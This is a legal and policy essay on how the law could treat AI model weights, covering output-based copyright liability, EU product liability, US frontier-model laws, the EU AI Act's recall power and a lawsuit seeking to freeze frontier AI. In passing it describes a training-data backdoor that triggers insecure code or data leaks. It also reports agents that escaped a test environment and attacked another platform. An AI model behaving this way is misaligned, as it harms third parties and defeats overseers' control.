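The output theory would hold people responsible for causing an unlawful output, but a user, a system operator and a model developer may all have contributed to it. American courts usually require "volition" for direct infringement, meaning roughly that the defendant did the copying and didn't just own the machine. Haviv and colleagues rely on several cases about this requirement. In *Cablevision* (2008), a cable company ran video recorders in its own data centre for customers to operate remotely. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, held that the customer who chose a programme made the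 copy, not the company.

If that reasoning covered chatbots, the user who typed the prompt would be the one who made the infringing copy. OpenAI would not be directly liable, and after *Cox* it would rarely be liable for contributing to the user's infringement. The author could sue the user, but the user may be a teenager who wanted a plot summary for homework, and probably has a decent fair use defence. Moving responsibility from the weights to the outputs would then leave the author with nobody worth suing over either.

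Courts can avoid this by treating the developer as the one who makes the output. Cablevision's customers knew which film they were recording, but someone who asks a chatbot for a story doesn't know that a paragraph of it will come from a published novel. The developer chose the training data and built the model, and the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's song lyrics largely for that reason. Stein's October 2025 ruling also treats the claim over outputs as a claim of direct infringement. Courts could instead follow Advocate General Szpunar's approach to chatbot answers, which depends partly on the provider's precautions. Without some such rule, developers have little reason to build the filters that the output theory relies on.

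### Defective but not forbidden

Product liability offers a middle position. It makes the manufacturer pay when a defect in a product, such as a car's bad brakes, injures someone, but it doesn't make the product illegal to own.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, expressly counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.) Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Product Law Perspective (2026), so a major update could bring an existing model under the new rules.

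A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If a company builds a medical app around another developer's model and the fault is in the model, the injured patient may be able to claim against both the company and the developer.

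The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that consumers in Germany will also be able to claim for lost data. The directive doesn't cover lost royalties, so it won't help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot recites. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion would protect a hobbyist who publishes a model, but it is unclear whether a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model would be protected.

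Weights alone are less clearly a product. The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books or mere source code, is not a product. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that they are information too. But they are probably better classed as software, since a short program can run them and people download them for what they do.

American plaintiffs have made similar claims under state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case about a teenager's suicide, the judge let product liability claims go ahead only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed and encouraged him to depend on it.

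These claims can concern the system or the weights. If an app fails to check its users' ages, the fault is in the system. If a model tends to agree with whatever a distressed user writes, the fault may well be in the weights, because training largely determines how a model responds. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A jury can then compare retraining the model with adding a safeguard around it, without deciding whether the model should exist.

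But product liability still requires an injury, so it doesn't apply to any of Models A to D while they stay in the safe. It also may not cover harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, since the EU directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have made responsibility for harm during testing part of the European debate. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing it back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

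### When the output comes too late

Open weights are the most common difficulty for the output theory, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters. Its supporters can reply that the person who runs the model without a filter causes the output and should be held responsible for it. This reply is usually good enough for copyright. Hardly anyone will set up a 70-billion-parameter model to read *Harry Potter* when pirated copies are easy to find online, so the author loses little if a few people do. The reply is much weaker for fraud or weapons, where one anonymous user abroad can do serious harm and never face a court.

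Stolen weights raise the same problem, except that the developer never chose to release them. The law can punish the thief, but the thief may work for a foreign intelligence service and be out of reach. Injured people might sue the developer for poor security, though American courts are often reluctant to blame a company for what criminals did with its stolen property. If a court did hold the developer liable, the reason would be how the developer stored the weights. The output theory is compatible with that ruling only if a developer may owe a duty of care over the file before the file has produced anything.

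A hidden trigger is harder to deal with. Someone who tampers with the training data may be able to make a model behave normally until a user enters a certain phrase, and then write insecure code or leak data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that mixing harmless data into tampered data can sometimes create such a trigger. The model's outputs may be faultless for years, so under a strict output theory nothing is wrong with the model until someone enters the phrase.

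That seems mistaken, because the weights were dangerous all along. But a ban on possessing such models wouldn't work well either, since the people who hold them usually can't detect the trigger and would break the law without knowing it. It makes more sense to punish whoever planted the trigger, whether or not anyone has used it, and to treat the model as a defective product if it later injures someone. A buyer who discovers the trigger before anyone is injured might also be able to sue the seller for breach of contract.

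Some harms are too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $50 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the company. Making the company liable for every harmful output wouldn't change that, even if courts worked perfectly.

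Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier model and might insist on precautions. But no insurer could cover $5 trillion, and money wouldn't compensate people who had died. Governments faced much the same difficulty with nuclear power. Many require a reactor's operator to carry insurance and cap what it must pay after an accident, but they also require it to get a licence before switching the reactor on.

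## What follows for safety rules on weights

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to release an AI model. As Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary security assessments with federal agencies and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. State legislatures in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 had already gone further, passing bills that would have stopped developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if it had never harmed anyone, but neither ban is law today.

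### The release bans that lawmakers dropped

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have barred a developer from making such a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. In that case, the developer could have used the model only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

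This was a limited artifact theory. A developer could have broken the law before the model produced anything for a customer. But the bill restricted release and use, so keeping Model C in its safe would have been lawful. Whether a risk is unreasonable also depends on the precautions, so the same weights might have been lawful behind a good filter but unlawful if offered for download.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months later and made that objection look stronger. The objection is a reason to find a better test for which models the law covers, but it doesn't show that a release ban is wrong.

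New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, had a similar ban on deployment. JD Supra pointed out that the Act defined "critical harm" but left "unreasonable risk", the hardest part, for regulators and courts to define. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, the governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The changes removed the ban and a yearly outside audit, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

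### Duties on developers

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue of around $500 million or more.

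The duties apply to whoever trained the model and don't pass to people who obtain a copy of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, host or build on other people's models aren't covered. The position of someone who trains a downloaded model further is less clear. Davis Polk, another law firm, reads the threshold as including later fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether a person who adds a day's training to a huge open model must count all the operations from its earlier training.

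SB 53 also moved away from SB 1047 on stolen weights. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, treated theft of a model as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis describes this as narrowing some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. This change follows the output theory, and it seems a mistake here, because a state that learns of the theft only after someone has been killed or injured can no longer do much about it.

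These laws can still produce something like a release ban. Under New York's law, a developer's framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how the developer reviews its precautions before deploying a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must also follow their frameworks, so a company that commits to withholding any model that fails a certain test breaks the law if it releases one. But the company chooses the test, and can change it as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

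Congress could override these rules. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply above 10²⁶ operations, require published frameworks, and make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Their earlier draft would have displaced state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). There is still no federal standard. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think one is possible now that Democrats are about to control both chambers, but they expect the patchwork of state laws to continue.

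### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU comes closest to letting a regulator act against a particular model. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the Act covers Llama 3.1 405B, which the American laws don't. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of how many people use it.

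Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. If that isn't enough, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk before the Commission asks for mitigation after an evaluation. A recall has to meet only the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would surely expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since it is harsher than mitigation.

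The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers models that developers give away as well as those they sell, because the Act's definition of making a model available includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity (quoted in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*). It doesn't cover a model that is only kept in storage, because nobody has put that model on the market.

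| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute trigger | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No release, and no use beyond testing |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No deployment |
| RAISE Act as amended | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer must follow its own framework |
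| SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Developer must follow its own framework |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

### A lawsuit against models that don't exist yet

Some American campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for legislatures. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into such systems on its own.

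Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with the public's health, safety or property. Its evidence includes the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents. In one of them, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had escaped their test environment attacked another company's platform in July.

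The order would apply earlier than any other rule on models, because it would forbid making a file that doesn't yet exist. Its only ground would be the model's capability. But like an order to delete a model, it would bind only the defendants. If Moonshot published an equally capable model the next day, anyone in California could download it.

The plaintiffs' evidence doesn't match the order they want. The incidents involved models that already exist, and the order as reported would leave those in use. The plaintiffs can reply that the danger grows with capability, and that a company that can't control its present models shouldn't build stronger ones. That is a sensible policy argument, but a judge would have to predict what a future model will do. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a model is "more capable" when it is better at chemistry and worse at law.

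The companies will probably object that these decisions belong to the legislature. California courts sometimes refuse to use this statute to settle complex economic policy, and they won't use it to condemn something the legislature has permitted. But the state's supreme court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that failing to prohibit an activity isn't the same as permitting it, and SB 53 requires developers to disclose and manage risks without declaring that they may build any model they choose. The plaintiffs' right to sue looks less doubtful. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and in 2023 the same court accepted a similar loss as enough for a doctors' association to sue.

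Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the suit as of 13 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The states' requests are easier to grant than a freeze, because a company could meet the conditions and keep developing models.

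### What should trigger a rule?

Every law in the table sets its threshold as a number of operations, so all of them share the weakness of the old export control. Better training methods let new models reach the same abilities below the threshold.

How long a threshold continues to cover models with a given level of ability depends on how fast training methods improve. Training Model C took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the training needed for its abilities fell threefold a year, a new model with the same abilities would fall below the American threshold in about eight months and the European one in about two years and nine months. If it fell tenfold a year, those times would be less than four months and about 16 months, respectively.

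Lawmakers can let someone adjust the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, the European Commission can already do it, and a California State Assembly committee wanted to let a state body redefine, from 2027, which models SB 1047 covered. But lowering the threshold fast enough would bring in many models that can't help anyone build anything dangerous. Cutting it tenfold each year for three years would take it from 10²⁶ to 10²³, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

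Compute therefore works best as an easy way to decide who has to run tests, but it is a poor way to decide which models are unlawful. Test results are much closer to what people worry about. A test can still miss an ability if the testers prompt the model badly or someone later finds a better method of drawing the ability out, and a developer that writes its own test has an obvious reason to make it easy. Regulators would also need the power to test smaller models when they have reason for suspicion, such as a model having been trained on another model's answers about nerve agents.

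The simplest trigger for a safety rule is the developer's declared purpose. This works well for tools like Model D but is useless for Model C, whose developer would truthfully say it had built a general assistant.

### Which acts, and who has to prove what?

A rule that applies only when a model is released comes too late to prevent some harms. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's platform during an evaluation. Bot Mutiny also cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents, and that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. SB 1047 would have restricted a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, and the amended RAISE Act requires developers to consider the risks before using one extensively inside the company. Each additional server that holds a copy of the weights is also another place to steal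 them from.

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the rule. Suppose 1,000 new models need testing and 50 of them are really dangerous. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 |
| Share that is dangerous | 30% | 1.2% |

If a regulator has to show that a model is more likely than not dangerous, it loses every case on this evidence, including the 40 it is right about. If a developer has to show that the risk is below 1%, it can't release any of the 1,000 models, including the 855 that are safe and passed. A better rule than either would let a flag shift the burden of proof, so that a developer can release a model that passes but has to produce better evidence for one that is flagged.

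Safety rules should also let developers fix a dangerous model. A filter may make one safe enough to offer through a website, whereas a pirated DVD stays unlawful even with a warning added. If the weights are published, the safeguard has to be in the weights themselves and still work after people modify them. Rounding the weights restored much of the knowledge that researchers had removed from models, so safety tests for open weights should include rounding and some further training.

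A model can become less dangerous without being changed. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in widely used software, fixing those flaws removes much of the danger. Any ban on releasing it should therefore expire or come up for review.

### Recalling a public file

The EU AI Act defines a recall for systems, not models, as returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can do all of this when the weights are closed. Anthropic switched off two models for everybody in June, after the Commerce Department's letter.

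With open weights, a developer can take down its download page, ask other sites to do the same, and warn the people who have copies, if it knows who they are. That would stop many businesses from using the model, which may be worth doing when the danger is an accident in ordinary use, but it does little against someone who wants to misuse the model. If 1,000 people have a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that all the copies disappear is about one in 23,000. A single remaining copy is enough to put the model back online. SB 1047 effectively allowed for this, since its shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies a developer controlled.

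If a developer wrongly withholds a model's weights, people lose some months of a useful model, and the developer can correct the mistake by publishing them. A wrong decision to publish can't be corrected, so legislators who are unsure should put the review before the release. The California State Assembly made the similar point in another analysis that waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to limit the harm if capabilities suddenly jump.

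Delaying the release of weights also holds back researchers, who need them to study how models work, and small companies, which need models they can run themselves. A delay imposed on one developer protects the public only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model, perhaps four months later if Mozilla's estimate is right. Four months might be enough to repair the software that a hacking model could attack, but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Developers could shorten the dispute by offering a model through a website first and publishing its weights only after outsiders have spent some time trying to misuse it.

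### What carries over from other fields

A safety law has little reason to outlaw a model for its origin, since training on pirated books doesn't make a model better at building weapons. A model's contents matter a bit more because it might have memorized a dangerous recipe, but people mostly fear the advice Model C works out for a particular user.

Safety rules on weights can reasonably consider a model's purpose, as contraband laws do for other items. If somebody trains a model specifically to design nerve agents for an attack, it would be reasonable to make possessing that model an offence, as Britain does with abuse-image generators, but with better protection for researchers than British law provides.

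A model's capability is a good reason to restrict what people do with it, and the rules can follow export control in requiring a licence for risky transfers. But they shouldn't copy export control's exemption for published material, because publishing dangerous weights is the riskiest thing a developer can do with them. An American law without that exemption would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

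Lemley and Cooper's test for a copy, which depends on how easily someone can extract a work, also suits dangerous abilities. A model that tells anyone who asks how to make a weapon is more dangerous than one that does so only for an expert after weeks of effort. Copyright's remedies are much less useful here, because a licence fee can fully compensate a songwriter, but no one can sell permission to risk other people's lives.

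### Model C under four rules

At present, the developer of Model C could publish the model's weights from California. SB 53 would only require the developer to release a report on the model and follow its own framework. In the EU, the Commission could ask the developer to hold the model back.

A release ban like SB 1047's would leave the developer free to keep Model C and test it. Publishing the weights would be unlawful if they gave substantially more help with weapons than people can already get elsewhere. Offering the model through a website might be lawful with good filters. The developer would decide for itself whether a release was lawful, and the state could sue if it disagreed. Suing works tolerably well against a website, because a court can order the developer to close it. For published weights, the lawsuit would come too late unless the state heard about the plan in advance.

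Licensing solves that problem, because the developer has to apply for permission first. An official could let Model C run behind filters but refuse permission to publish its weights. The drawbacks are delay, the chance that officials favour established companies, and the expertise a regulator would need to examine a model. Requiring a licence only to publish the weights of models that tests have flagged would keep the number of applications small.

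A possession offence is the worst choice for Model C. Suppose a hospital is using the model to summarise patients' notes when someone discovers that it can explain how to make a nerve agent. The hospital would immediately become an offender without having done anything. If the offence required knowledge, the developer would have a strong reason not to test the model, since a bad result would make a valuable asset illegal to keep. The developer also couldn't keep a copy to study what had gone wrong without risking prosecution.

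Under a duty of care, the developer would have to take reasonable precautions for as long as it held the model, including testing it, limiting who could copy it and protecting the drive in the safe. Product liability would make the developer pay only after an injury. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its registration statement, that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. So a regulator should be able to enforce the duty before anyone is hurt, for example by fining a developer that left the key in the safe door.
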